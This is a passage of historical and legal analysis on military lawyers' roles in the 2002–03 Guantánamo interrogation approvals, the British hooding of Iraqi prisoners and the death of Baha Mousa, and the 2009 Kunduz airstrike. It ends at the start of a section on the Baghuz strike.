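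That complaint is largely fair, but the camp's legal adviser had come to want the techniques herself, as its commander did. In February 2003, after the approval had been withdrawn, she e-mailed a Pentagon lawyer to say that the camp needed isolation and 20-hour interrogations approved immediately.

Dunlavey's staff may also have claimed Beaver's approval without asking for it. An earlier memo dated 1 October said that the staff judge advocate had reviewed a plan for interrogating Khatani and found it legally sufficient. Beaver told the committee that nobody had consulted her about the plan. Dunlavey did not recall whether he had consulted her, and said that the statement might have been based on what his staff told him.

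### The objections of November 2002

General James Hill, the head of Southern Command, forwarded the request to the Joint Chiefs on 25 October. He considered Categories I and II "legal and humane" but was unsure about Category III, especially the death threats, and asked lawyers from the Defense and Justice Departments to review it. The Joint Staff, which works for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked the military services for comments.

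The Air Force answered that some of the techniques could count as torture under the federal statute. The Marine Corps said the plan was not legally sufficient and would expose service members to prosecution. The Army Judge Advocate General's office found that the death threats and the wet towel appeared to be clear violations of the torture statute, and that several Category II techniques were inhumane. The Navy was milder than the others. It supported developing "advanced" techniques but wanted a more detailed legal and policy review.

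Dalton had to turn these comments into advice for the chairman, General Richard Myers. She thought Beaver's analysis "woefully inadequate" and arranged a video conference with Guantánamo, Southern Command and military intelligence specialists so that her staff could do their own analysis. According to Dalton, Myers then came back from a meeting and told her to stop because William Haynes, the Defense Department's General Counsel, was worried about how many people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. Dalton said this was the only time in the job that anyone had told her to stop analysing a request. Her staff had already begun drafting a reply for Myers to send to Hill, saying that the plan was not legally sufficient.

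Myers did not dispute Dalton's account but did not remember the conversation. Haynes said it was possible but that he did not recall it, and that he had not known the services' memoranda existed. Dalton said that her staff had briefed his office on the memoranda and that Haynes himself knew of the concerns. The committee could not prove what Haynes knew, but Dalton's version fits better with the unfinished draft and with Joint Staff records showing that the review stopped.

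On 27 November Haynes recommended that Rumsfeld approve all of Categories I and II and, from Category III, only the grabbing, poking and pushing. He wrote that every Category III technique "may be legally available" but that blanket approval was not warranted. He later said that he had "probably" read Beaver's brief and that he had written no legal analysis of his own. Rumsfeld signed Haynes's memo on 2 December and added by hand at the bottom that he stood for eight to ten hours a day, and asked why detainees could be made to stand for only four.

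Haynes told the committee that he had raised legal concerns with Rumsfeld before making the recommendation. But Dalton's staff never finished reviewing the request and the services' objections to it, and the only written legal analysis supporting the decision came from the most junior lawyer involved.

### Mora's challenge

Alberto Mora, the Navy's General Counsel and senior civilian lawyer, was not responsible for interrogations, but he oversaw the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, whose agents were at Guantánamo to build criminal cases. On 17 December its director told him that intelligence staff at the camp were abusing detainees. Mora's *Statement for the Record* (2004), a memorandum for the Navy's inspector general, describes what followed day by day. He wrote this account of his own conduct eighteen months later, but attached e-mails from the time.

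The service's chief psychologist, Michael Gelles, showed him extracts from interrogation logs and explained "force drift", the tendency of interrogators who get some result from force to believe that more force will get more. Guards may order a detainee to stand for hours, for example, and if he lies down, somebody has to make him stand up again. Gelles feared that young interrogators with little training would slide into torture this way without anyone ordering it.

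Mora obtained copies of Rumsfeld's approval and Beaver's brief from the Army's general counsel, and on 20 December he took his objections to Haynes. He asked whether "deprivation of light and auditory stimuli" allowed interrogators to lock a man in a completely dark cell for a month, and whether they could exploit a phobia by putting him in a coffin. The approval set no outer limit, and Mora thought combinations of techniques could amount to torture even where single ones did not. Haynes disagreed that the techniques were torture but promised to consider the matter. Mora assumed busy people had made a mistake and left for a family holiday in Miami.

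When Mora learned on 6 January 2003 that nothing had changed, he began to suspect a deliberate policy. He spoke to the Under Secretary of the Navy, an assistant to Rumsfeld and the other services' senior lawyers. On 9 January he gave Haynes a draft memorandum by a Navy lawyer, Commander Stephen Gallotta, with the services' November objections attached, which Haynes may already have seen. On 15 January Mora delivered his own draft, which called most Category II and all Category III techniques unlawful. He said he would sign it that afternoon unless he heard that the techniques were being suspended. Later that day Haynes returned the draft and told him that Rumsfeld was suspending the techniques.

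Mora's threat to sign a written objection may not have been the only reason Rumsfeld withdrew the approval. Haynes had told Mora on 10 January that Rumsfeld knew of his concerns. Hill recalled that Rumsfeld telephoned him days before the withdrawal to ask whether Khatani's interrogation should continue, accepted his advice to continue it, and then called again to stop it. The threat still shows why a written record matters. Mora had argued in person for almost four weeks, and the approval ended on the day he planned to put a signed objection on file.

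The withdrawal came after interrogators had questioned Khatani for about seven weeks. A plan dated 12 November had set out 20-hour sessions with four hours of rest between them. From 15 January, interrogators used only Category I techniques on him.

### The Working Group

Along with the withdrawal, Rumsfeld ordered Haynes to set up a group to assess the legal, policy and operational issues. Mary Walker, the Air Force's general counsel, chaired the group, which included the services' civilian general counsels and their top uniformed lawyers. An early draft of the group's legal analysis adopted Gallotta's conclusion that courts would probably treat the death threats and simulated suffocation as torture.

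An opinion that Haynes had requested from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel soon replaced that draft. The office's legal opinions bind the executive branch in practice. (It later supplied one for the American strikes on suspected drug boats in 2025.) A draft of the opinion arrived within about two weeks, and Walker, at Haynes's direction, told members that it would replace their own analysis. According to Dalton, they could not argue against it. Mora's office tried to add a section on the Eighth Amendment, and Mora warned Walker that the opinion was unreliable. She replied that she disagreed and believed that Haynes did too.

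John Yoo, the opinion's main author, signed the final version on 14 March 2003. He limited the definition of torture to pain as intense as that of a serious injury such as organ failure. He also wrote that the criminal laws against assault, maiming and torture did not apply to properly authorised military interrogations of enemy combatants in an armed conflict. Even if they did, he argued, the Justice Department could not enforce them, because in wartime the President alone decides how to defeat the enemy. Beaver had wanted somebody to grant interrogators immunity in advance, and Yoo's opinion nearly did so.

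Mora objected that Yoo had ignored the Supreme Court's test from the *Youngstown* case of 1952, in which the Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills. Under that test, presidential power is weakest when the President acts against the will of Congress, and Congress had made torture a crime. Mora also doubted that a prison in Cuba counted as a battlefield. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel later in 2003, found no basis for Yoo's theory in earlier opinions or court decisions, and in December he told Haynes not to rely on it.

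On 4 February the group circulated a draft that recommended 36 techniques, including waterboarding. A chart rated each technique green, yellow or red under various bodies of law and policy. All 36 were green under customary international law, because Yoo had concluded that it did not constrain the United States. Dalton called that column "absolutely wrong legally" and asked Walker's group to delete it. Mora's record here is less consistent than his reputation suggests. He writes that Haynes asked at a meeting, probably that day, whether the chart conformed to law. By his own account, Mora said that it did, and he believes everyone else agreed. He may have been looking at a different version of the chart.

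The uniformed lawyers objected in writing in early 2003. Major General Jack Rives, the Air Force's deputy Judge Advocate General, wrote on 5 and 6 February. The Navy's Judge Advocate General, Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, wrote on 6 February, the Marine Corps's Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler on 27 February and the Army's Major General Thomas Romig on 3 March. They pointed out that Yoo's opinion did not address the Uniform Code of Military Justice, under which several of the techniques were crimes on their face. They warned that interrogators and their commanders could be prosecuted at home and that foreign courts might try them as well.

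Much of what the military lawyers wrote concerned the rules' consequences as well as their legality. They warned that enemies might treat captured Americans the same way, and that the United States would find it harder to protest. Officially approving conduct that the services had trained their people to regard as unlawful would also damage discipline and self-respect. Sandkuhler added that enemy soldiers would be less willing to surrender and friendly nations less willing to help. A civilian lawyer in the Justice Department would probably not think of most of these points, which is a good reason to have lawyers in uniform.

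The March draft kept all 36 techniques. On 28 March Rumsfeld met his senior advisers and settled on 24, 19 of them from the Army manual. He left out waterboarding, stress positions and hooding. The committee does not establish how far the objections influenced him. Myers had said at a meeting on 11 March that some of the techniques could be illegal depending on how far interrogators took them, so at least one adviser had accepted part of the argument.

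The new policy for Guantánamo followed in April and allowed commanders to request further techniques case by case. Later in 2003 they requested them for the detainee Mohamedou Slahi, and interrogators began using them on him before the request was approved. The group's final report, dated 4 April, recommended 35 techniques. Haynes's deputy ordered that the participants not receive it. Mora assumed the report had never been finished, until he heard it mentioned in a televised hearing in May 2004.

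### Why more lawyers did not help

A thorough review by any senior lawyer would probably have exposed the faults in Beaver's brief. A rule that written dissent must accompany the file to the person who signs might have been enough for the services' November objections. Neither remedy would have changed the outcome in the Working Group. The services' top lawyers objected in writing, and Haynes said Rumsfeld knew of their concerns. They lost the legal argument because another office had the authority to settle it, and they could only wait for that office to change its position.

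Critics often call such a process opinion shopping, which means seeking further legal opinions until one permits what the decision-maker wants. It can work even if every lawyer is honest, because a client who consults ten competent lawyers and hears no from nine can still rely on the one who says yes.

Whether Haynes did this depends on what he expected to hear. In April 2008 he told the committee he had "very, very likely" read an August 2002 opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel before making his recommendation to Rumsfeld, and he remembered it as very permissive. However, he had testified in 2006 that he did not have a copy at the time, and in June 2008 he could not say when he first read it. If the April recollection is right, he asked for a new opinion in January 2003 knowing roughly what it would say. In his favour, the executive branch normally takes hard legal questions to this office,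 and both Hill and the Army had asked for a Justice Department review. But they had wanted a review that weighed the objections. Haynes also stopped the group's lawyers from criticising the opinion he got, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted the best answer.

### The defence

Officials defended the techniques mainly by pointing to the threat. Haynes told Mora on 9 January that some officials considered them necessary for a few detainees who might know about the September 11 attacks and plans for new ones. *Press Briefing by White House Counsel Judge Alberto Gonzales* (White House, 2004) opens with Gonzales reminding reporters whom the country was fighting. Mora told Haynes that he would probably apply the torture himself, and accept the consequences, if a detainee knew of an imminent nuclear attack on an American city. But he did not think that this justified changing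 the law, or that Guantánamo presented such a case.

Khatani's interrogation offers some evidence on whether harsher methods were necessary. In April 2003 Major General Geoffrey Miller, by then the camp's commander, reported that interrogators and analysts attributed Khatani's cooperation to a failed polygraph test, to news that other prisoners were talking and to the prospect of going home. Interrogators had used only Category I techniques for nearly three months before the report. It did not list the earlier, harsher treatment as a cause, though that treatment may still have contributed, and one prisoner's case cannot settle the question.

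Haynes and Rumsfeld could also claim restraint, since they rejected most of Category III in December 2002 and a third of the group's list in spring 2003. Hill said in 2004 that lawyers had reviewed the techniques and found them acceptable, and that he had asked for a further review.

In February 2003 Mora asked Yoo whether the President could order torture. Yoo said yes, and defended his answer by saying that his job was to state the law. He said Mora's objections were a matter of policy, which the administration might wish to discuss. When Mora asked where he could have that discussion, Yoo suggested the Pentagon, but the Pentagon's working group was then relying on Yoo's legal advice. Beaver had also left the policy judgement to people above her. Lawyers at both ends of the chain had therefore declared the techniques lawful in the belief that somebody else would decide whether they were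 wise.

### The statute of 2004

In October 2004, months after photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq became public, Congress passed the ban on interfering with the independent advice of the services' Judge Advocates General. The ban is part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2005 and also protects judge advocates attached to military units when they advise commanders. An instruction like Walker's, that the services' lawyers could not contradict an outside opinion, could now be challenged as interference.

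The ban binds only the Defense Department, not the White House or the Justice Department, and an opinion of the Office of Legal Counsel carries as much weight as before. The ban does not require anyone to seek or follow a judge advocate's advice, and it does not protect civilian lawyers such as Mora. It also would not have helped Beaver, who by her own account asked more senior lawyers for comments and received none.

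## The British hooding of prisoners in Iraq, 2003

In the spring of 2003, as Rumsfeld settled the new interrogation rules for Guantánamo, Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Mercer objected to the British army's treatment of prisoners in Iraq. Mercer was the senior legal adviser of the 1st (UK) Armoured Division, which had invaded southern Iraq that March. Unlike the lawyers in the Pentagon's working group, he got what he asked for, and within five days of his complaint two senior commanders had ordered troops to stop hooding prisoners. But in September, British soldiers in Basra hooded an Iraqi civilian, Baha Mousa, for almost 24 of the 36 hours they held him, and he died in their custody.

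The government set up a public inquiry. Its terms of reference included finding out who had approved the "conditioning" of detainees, which means wearing them down before questioning (official page, *Baha Mousa Inquiry*). The chairman, Sir William Gage, concludes in *The Report of the Baha Mousa Inquiry* (2011) that many staff officers never learned of the ban on hooding.

### What Mercer saw

The British ran a prison camp near the port of Umm Qasr. An interrogation team had its own compound inside the camp and answered to an intelligence officer at divisional headquarters, whom the inquiry identified only as S002. The colonel who ran the camp supplied the team with guards but had no say in how it handled the people it questioned.

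This colonel complained before Mercer did. On about 24 or 25 March he saw prisoners in the sun, handcuffed and wearing plastic hoods, and told a captain on the team that this was unacceptable. The captain called it a legal interrogation tactic and promised to raise the matter with the division. Within days the colonel heard that the division knew about the methods and approved. He assumed that the approval came from Mercer, but Gage thinks he was mistaken. That assumption might have stopped a less stubborn officer, but the colonel alerted the division's media adviser and the Red Cross.

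Mercer came to the camp on 29 March for a meeting on other business. As he passed the compound, he saw 30 or 40 prisoners kneeling in lines or squatting, with their hands cuffed behind their backs and bags over their heads. A generator was running outside the interrogation tent, and he suspected its noise was meant to intimidate the prisoners. He went back after the meeting and challenged an officer, who assured him the treatment was permissible. The same day he wrote to the division's commander, Major General Robin Brims, about the hooding and what he called stress positions.

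Gage found Mercer honest and reliable, but did not accept on his evidence alone that the team was using stress positions, because Mercer had not watched long enough to know whether the prisoners could move. The team's operations officer also gave an innocent explanation for the generators, saying that they powered the lights and stood between the tents so that nobody could overhear the interrogation next door.

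### Security or interrogation

S002 replied to Mercer on 30 March and defended hooding as a security measure. The interrogators said hoods kept prisoners from learning the camp's layout, agreeing on a story, or identifying those who cooperated. S002 cited a British military publication in support, but the publication did not mention hooding, as Mercer noted beside the passage ("No ref to hooding").

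Mercer then took the question to the British national headquarters, the level above the division. Its lawyers, Captain Neil Brown and Major Gavin Davies, disagreed with him. They accepted that nobody could use hoods to aid interrogation, because the Third Geneva Convention forbids coercing prisoners of war to obtain information. But they thought hooding for security was lawful if it lasted no longer than absolutely necessary. At least two other military lawyers largely agreed with them, including one of Mercer's colleagues at the division. Mercer thought the law did not permit hooding at all, but that soldiers could block a prisoner's sight in other ways, such as with goggles.

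The national headquarters' answer depended heavily on facts supplied by S002, who was defending the practice. Davies had never seen the hooding. He reported to his commanders that a few prisoners might have spent up to 24 hours in hoods, and he understood from S002 that these cases were exceptional. The interrogation team's commander later told the inquiry that some prisoners' time in hoods could have added up to several days. Davies also reported that the team kept new prisoners awake so that they would not be rested for interrogation, which S002 later admitted had no security purpose. Since Davies knew the team was keeping prisoners awake for this reason, he should have been more suspicious of what he was told about the hoods.

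Interrogators also valued the "shock of capture", the confusion and low morale of a new prisoner. The operations officer conceded that hooding could help maintain it, and Gage found that this was part of his thinking, though not his main reason. S002 knew about this benefit but did not mention it to Mercer. He also did not pass on the opinion of the officer in charge of interrogation training, who said he had told S002 that hooding was lawful but blindfolds were better, because a hood could overheat a prisoner and restrict his breathing. Gage did not find that S002 had set out to mislead anyone.

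The lawyers had little written guidance to settle the argument. In 1972 the prime minister, Edward Heath, had banned five techniques that British forces had used on internees in Northern Ireland: hooding, wall-standing, noise, and deprivation of sleep and of food and water. Brown knew of the ban but understood it to apply to interrogation. A 1997 policy called for a detailed interrogation directive, including legal advice, for operations like the one in Iraq. The officers who drafted the Iraq directive had never heard of the policy and did not specify which methods interrogators could use. One of them told the inquiry that he would have included the 1972 ban if he had received clearer guidance. The lawyer who advised the prison camp looked for a rule after seeing hooded prisoners. He found draft guidance that allowed blindfolds for security and did not pursue the matter.

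The press later gave much attention to e-mails between Mercer and Rachel Quick, a lawyer at the permanent joint headquarters, about whether the European Convention on Human Rights applied in Iraq. The e-mails were sent on 24 March, five days before Mercer complained about hooding, so Quick was not rejecting that complaint. Gage also found that the dispute over the Convention made no significant difference to how the national headquarters dealt with hoods.

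### Two spoken orders

Commanders acted before the lawyers agreed. On about 1 April the Red Cross complained about the treatment of prisoners at the interrogation site. Air Marshal Brian Burridge, who led the national headquarters, immediately ordered hooding to stop. He remembered giving the order in the corridor outside his office, and told the inquiry that he had considered the practice unlawful and inappropriate. S002 flew to the camp, stopped the use of double hoods and plastic bags, and arranged for more tents for shade.

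By 3 April, Brims had given his own order banning hoods. He knew that the lawyers disagreed, and he imposed the ban as a matter of policy because hooding did not suit the kind of campaign he wanted to fight. His chief of staff, Colonel Patrick Marriott, considered hooding inhumane and also worried about how it would look on camera, since the army had come to rescue Iraq from a dictator who used such methods. Units could apply for an exception, but none did while Brims was in command. Because the ban rested on policy, Mercer had obtained it without winning the legal argument, and lawyers who thought security hooding was lawful had no reason to change their minds.

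Marriott probably announced Brims's order banning hooding on one of the division's twice-daily conference calls. About 60 or 70 people normally took part, and the ban may have been one line on a long agenda. The chief of staff of the 7th Armoured Brigade, Major Christopher Parker, estimated that 50 or more orders a day came over the division's radio network. Neither he nor his commander, Brigadier Graham Binns, heard about this one, and neither did the division's own deputy chief of staff. Parker suggested that the brigade staff might have thought the ban applied only to the prison camp.

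This is quite plausible. Brims meant the ban to apply everywhere, but neither he nor Marriott knew that many soldiers regarded hooding prisoners with sandbags at capture as standard procedure. All soldiers carried sandbags, whereas the interrogation team had brought only about a dozen blindfolds, which soon went missing. Brims thought he was correcting a detail, and said he might have announced the ban on the radio himself if it had seemed vital. A single sentence on a conference call was unlikely to make the infantry give up a habit.

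### The written order and the handovers

The division issued a written ban on hooding on 20 May in FRAGO 152, a fragmentary order (one that updates earlier orders). Mercer drafted an annex on the detention of civilians. The order referred to several deaths in custody and required units to use minimum force, hand detainees to the military police as soon as possible and treat them with dignity. It also stated, "Under no circumstances should their faces be covered as this might impair breathing". The 7th Armoured Brigade issued its own order the next day.

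Soon afterwards, the units that had received these orders began to go home. They handed over from the lowest level of command upwards, so that the new units would not all arrive at once.

| Level | Outgoing and incoming units | Handover in 2003 | Knowledge of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battlegroup (a battalion with attached troops) | 1st Black Watch to 1st Queen's Lancashire Regiment | 25–27 June | The Queen's Lancashires did not follow it |
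| Brigade | 7th Armoured to 19th Mechanised | 4 July | The 7th's last commander knew of the written order but not the spoken one |
| Division | 1st to 3rd | 10–12 July | The new commander did not hear of it; his chief of staff vaguely remembered a mention |

The officers at the division each expected somebody else to pass on the ban. Marriott thought the intelligence branch would hand over FRAGO 152. A captain in the planning branch thought prisoners were a matter for the lawyers. Major General Peter Wall, who had succeeded Brims in May, expected the military police staff, the lawyers or possibly the operations staff to deal with prisoners. Wall had been Burridge's chief of staff and knew of Burridge's ban, but did not know that Brims had issued one too. The incoming chief of staff, Colonel Richard Barrons, assumed that the brigades and battalions would tell their own replacements. Gage thought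 this reasonable and did not blame him. Gage also rejected the common explanation that the army had lost its "corporate knowledge" in the handover, because many officers in the outgoing force had never known about the ban.

The army had also relaxed another of Mercer's safeguards. According to REDRESS's *Submission to Baha Mousa Public Inquiry* (2009), he had given units six hours to transfer the prisoners they captured, because holding them longer carried a known "danger point". A new order in June extended the limit to 14 hours and let battlegroups question prisoners themselves, partly because they had been sending the camp too many people. REDRESS campaigns for survivors of torture, and it was arguing a case when the inquiry had not yet made its findings. But if it is right about Mercer's reason, the new rule let units hold prisoners well past the point he considered dangerous. The soldiers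 who held Baha Mousa exceeded even the new limit by many hours.

### The detention room in Basra

The Queen's Lancashires held Mousa and the other detainees at the battlegroup's base from Sunday 14 September. Corporal Donald Payne told the Sunday night guards to keep them hooded, silent and in stress positions. He also punched and kicked them, and showed visitors what the soldiers called "the choir" by striking the detainees so that they cried out. On Sunday evening several soldiers joined him in what Gage calls a "Free for All". During the night, guards hit detainees to keep them awake or force them back into position, while two interrogators questioned them. One lance corporal said that by Monday morning the detainees looked as though they had been in a car crash.

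People other than the guards knew about the violence. Soldiers escorting a television crew saw Payne demonstrate the choir, and Gage notes that Payne seemed unafraid of being reported. Another visitor told a captain what he had seen, and the captain went to look but did not act promptly. A different officer told two guards that the detainees might be connected with the murder of three British military policemen, which risked provoking revenge. No evidence implicated any of the detainees in a British death.

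Mousa died on Monday night with at least 93 injuries. The inquiry attributed his death to a combination of hunger, thirst, heat, exhaustion, fear, earlier injuries, hooding and stress positions, followed by a struggle with his guards.

The Ministry of Defence argued that the men who abused the detainees must have known it was wrong, whatever the directives said. This is surely true of the beatings, but less obvious for hooding and stress positions. Major Royce, of the Queen's Lancashires, had asked two officers, Robinson and Clifton, about both practices and about conditioning. Gage says that Royce would not have needed to ask if the ban had reached the whole division. He found that clear written instructions might have prevented at least some of the abuse. Several guards admitted slapping detainees to keep them in stress positions, so a ban on those positions would have removed one reason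 for hitting them, though perhaps not for Payne.

At headquarters, Mercer had needed to persuade a few senior officers, most of whom already disliked hooding. To protect prisoners in Basra, his advice had to reach soldiers he had never met, whose commanders had replaced the ones he advised. Somebody had to pass on the order, supply goggles, train new arrivals and visit detention rooms to check whether hoods were still in use. The division's deputy chief of staff knew of no procedure for checking compliance. A lawyer whose job was to advise the commander could not do most of this work, and none of it required a better legal opinion.

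### Who was responsible

Gage found that Payne and several guards had assaulted the detainees, and criticised soldiers who saw the abuse and failed to intervene or report it. He held Rodgers, who commanded the group involved in the Sunday evening attack, significantly responsible for it, although the evidence did not show that Rodgers was present. Seven soldiers had earlier faced criminal charges. Payne pleaded guilty to inhumane treatment, and the other six were acquitted.

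Gage blamed the missing rules on a systemic failure in the Ministry of Defence, which had let its staff forget both the 1972 ban and the 1997 policy. He did not hold the individual drafters of the Iraq directive responsible, but he criticised Lieutenant Colonel Ewan Duncan, an intelligence officer at the national headquarters who had supported hooding, for not asking whether other measures would have provided the same security. The ministry conceded that the hooding at the interrogation site had been "totally unacceptable". According to *Recommendations*, a chapter of the later Al-Sweady Inquiry's report, Gage made 73 recommendations, and the ministry initially decided to implement all but one, which concerned an interrogation technique called "harshing".

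### What the inquiry could establish

The Inquiries Act 2005 let Gage compel testimony and demand documents, so he could compare what people remembered with what they had written at the time. Brims, for example, said in written statements that Mercer, the division's lawyer, had told him hooding was legal in the circumstances. Mercer's memorandum of 29 March made this very unlikely, and under questioning Brims accepted that he had confused Mercer's opinion with those of other lawyers.

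S002 also claimed that Mercer had agreed to hooding before the fighting began. Gage rejected this, partly because S002 had not mentioned any such agreement in his reply of 30 March, where it would have been his best argument. Mercer's diary helped to date Brims's order. Mercer's account is therefore much better documented than the Afghan convoy lawyer's, which depended on his memory of what he had told his commander.

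The power to compel evidence had limits. The government claimed legal privilege over the Attorney General's advice. Out of respect for the Red Cross's confidentiality, Gage heard no evidence from its staff who had visited the camp. The permanent headquarters had not kept a final copy of the directive on interrogation. Brims could not remember receiving Mercer's memorandum, and Gage could not determine whether Brims had read it. Some guards said they had forgotten what happened, or played down what they had done, and Gage could not identify everyone who took part in the attack on Sunday evening.

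## Strikes called under emergency rules: Kunduz 2009 and Baghuz 2019

Nicholas Mercer saw hooded prisoners while his commander still had time to stop the practice. But when a commander calls an air strike to protect troops under attack, a legal adviser may hear of it only after the bombs have landed. Armed forces commonly let the commander on the spot use force in self-defence without the usual approvals or even the shortened review for dynamic targets.

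On 4 September 2009 a German colonel near Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, obtained American aircraft by declaring that his troops were in contact with the enemy, although they were not. The aircraft bombed two stolen fuel tankers and the people around them, including children. On 18 March 2019 American aircraft bombed a crowd at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, under self-defence rules, and an Air Force lawyer later reported the strike as a possible war crime.

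### Why armies need an exception

A patrol under fire cannot wait for planners to estimate the blast, a lawyer to question the intelligence and a general to decide, so self-defence rules give the decision to someone closer to the fight. The phrase "troops in contact" also helps a headquarters ration aircraft, because it shows which of the units asking for help are fighting.

The exception changes who decides and how fast, but not the law of armed conflict. Distinction, proportionality and the duty to take precautions still apply, although fewer precautions are feasible under fire.

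American self-defence rules let a commander respond to a hostile act or to hostile intent, meaning signs of an imminent attack, and sometimes do so on behalf of allied forces. Judging intent leaves more room for error than recognising gunfire, particularly when the commander relies on a partner's report.

The danger around Kunduz was real. According to the Generalbundesanwalt's *Ermittlungsverfahren gegen Oberst Klein und Hauptfeldwebel W* (2010), the federal prosecutor's decision on the strike, insurgents had attacked German forces more than 15 times a month on average. In the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll* (2010), Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, told a parliamentary inquiry that insurgents ambushed one of his companies on 3 September and wounded three soldiers, one critically. By that evening, he said, two of his companies were several hours away in the north, and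 he expected more fighting in the morning.

### The tankers on the sandbank

That same day insurgents hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). The tankers then became stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from the base. To lighten them, the insurgents got people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel.

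Klein feared that the insurgents would turn the tankers into bombs. He told the inquiry that a tanker bomb had killed 39 people in Kandahar on 25 August, and that only a weak police post stood between the sandbank and his base. He ruled out sending ground troops because he expected house-to-house fighting in the dark that would kill both soldiers and villagers.

An American B-1 bomber found the tankers at about a quarter past midnight. Klein watched its video in the command post of another unit on the base, which had a better screen than his own. He could see the vehicles and a group of people. His air controller, the sergeant who spoke to the pilots, estimated the group at about 70. The video could not show who they were, so Klein relied on one Afghan informant, who said they were all insurgents.

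Klein never spoke to the informant and did not know his identity. The informant spoke to an interpreter, the interpreter to an intelligence captain, and the captain to Klein. At Klein's request, the captain checked seven more times and got the same answer. Klein found the informant convincing because the man's description of the vehicles and their movements matched the video almost exactly. This was good evidence that the informant knew what was happening on the sandbank, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the people there. Asking the same man again also could not correct a mistake or a lie in his first answer.

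Klein did not take every opportunity to bomb. Earlier that night he had decided against destroying a wrecked German truck because inhabited buildings were nearby. He also rejected the B-1 crew's proposal to drop eight 500-pound bombs on the tankers, calling it absurd and saying he did not yet know enough to attack.

The B-1 ran low on fuel and left at 00.48. When the air controller asked the headquarters of ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, for a replacement, he learned he could have one only if the base declared "troops in contact". Klein made the declaration at about 1 a.m., although none of his troops were fighting at the river. Two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later.

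The declaration may have removed a second check. According to a press report in the Bundestag inquiry's files, Klein could order the strike on his own authority only if there was enemy contact and an acute threat. Otherwise, he would have had to involve ISAF headquarters in Kabul. The pilots asked twice whether friendly troops were in contact, but they were asking the command post that had made the claim, and it answered "confirmed" both times.

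The pilots also suggested a "show of force", a low pass over the tankers to scatter the people before any bombing. Klein refused. He knew the method because aircraft had flown a show of force for his troops on his first day in command, when he could not clearly identify the enemy. General Egon Ramms, a senior German officer at NATO quoted in the Bundestag files, said that the pilots had first asked whether they should aim at the tankers or at the people. The choice of target mattered because a warning pass would have done little to hinder a strike on two immobile tankers but would have ruined a strike meant to kill fighters.

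Klein chose 500-pound bombs over the heavier ones the pilots recommended, and the F-15s dropped two at 1.49 a.m. The Local's *Klein tells inquiry he ordered Kunduz air strike in a rush* (2010) reports that he later told the inquiry he was in a hurry because he did not know how long the aircraft would stay. If so, much of the time pressure came from the aircraft's schedule. The tankers had been stuck for hours, though they might have broken free at any moment.

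### The staff Klein let sleep

Klein told the inquiry that he had decided not to call in more of his staff for advice. It was after midnight, he assumed they could add no information, and he wanted key people to get a few hours' rest between two days of fighting. He described the others in the command post as the air controller, the intelligence captain and about six soldiers and civilians whom he knew only by sight. He did not mention a lawyer among them, and his reasons for letting the staff sleep would also apply to a legal adviser.

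He was probably right that a lawyer would have had no new information about the sandbank. A lawyer could still have asked which troops were in contact, or why Klein was sure that only insurgents would be taking free fuel from a tanker. Klein was in the command post for about an hour and a half before the bombs fell, which is long for dynamic targeting, so there was time to ask. But a tired lawyer might have accepted the informant's word, as Klein did.

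### How many people died

Nobody has established how many people died. A German team reached the site at 12.34 p.m., almost eleven hours after the strike, and found that people had already removed the bodies. The fire had burned many victims beyond recognition, and local religious custom ruled out exhumation.

An Afghan presidential commission counted 99 dead, 69 of them insurgents and 30 civilians. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan listed 109 dead and concluded that 74 civilians had been killed, many of them children. The German federal prosecutor thought it probable that about 50 people had been killed or injured, and that the Taliban among them clearly outnumbered the civilians. The Bundestag's inquiry found reports of between 14 and 142 deaths. Without admitting liability, Germany paid 5,000 dollars per person to the families of 91 people killed and to 11 people injured.

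### The German decision and the Strasbourg judgment

The federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation of Klein and the air controller in March 2010 and closed it on 16 April. His office's press release, *Ermittlungsverfahren wegen des Luftangriffs vom 4. September 2009 eingestellt* (Bundesanwaltschaft, 2010), calls the case the first full criminal review of an air strike with such deadly consequences ordered by German soldiers.

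The German war crimes code punishes a disproportionate attack only if the attacker expects the excessive civilian harm with certainty. Klein said he had expected no civilian harm, and the prosecutor believed him, citing the late hour, Ramadan, the distance of at least 850 metres to the nearest village and the informant's earlier reliability. The elements of murder under the ordinary criminal code were present, but an attack that international law permits is not a crime. The prosecutor held that international law permitted this one because Klein had no reason to suspect that civilians were there.

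He added that even if Klein ought to have foreseen several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage of destroying the fuel and killing Taliban fighters. This is a very permissive reading of proportionality, and the case did not depend on it. He also reasoned that the refused warning pass could have defeated the legitimate aim of killing the fighters.

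The false declaration hardly mattered to the prosecutor, who treated ISAF's rules of engagement as a self-imposed restriction, stricter than the law, so that breaking them did not make the strike unlawful. That is legally correct, but following the rules about contact would have brought a second headquarters into the decision. A commander who evades such a rule may face discipline, though in this case doing so did not weaken his defence against a criminal charge.

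The parliamentary inquiry, which reported in October 2011, was more critical. It found that Klein had made procedural mistakes and partly violated the rules of engagement. On the information available to the inquiry, it concluded that the strike was not proportionate and should not have been ordered. It also called his decision understandable, since he had acted to the best of his knowledge to protect his soldiers. The minutes of a Bundestag (2011) committee session on the lessons of the case attribute the failure to how little Klein knew about events on the sandbank.

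Abdul Hanan, whose sons aged 12 and eight died in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the criminal investigation had been inadequate. The judges agreed that Germany had a duty under the European Convention on Human Rights to investigate the deaths, even though they had occurred in a war abroad. They held unanimously that Germany had not violated that duty, according to the court's press release, reprinted in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The ECCHR, a Berlin human rights organisation, welcomed the first holding and regretted the second in *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany's responsibility* (2021). The court did not rule on whether Klein's order was lawful, which was not the question before it.

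### The strike at Baghuz

By March 2019 the Islamic State held only a patch of ground near Baghuz, where its fighters lived among many women and children. The Syrian Democratic Forces, a militia allied with the United States, were attacking it with American air support.

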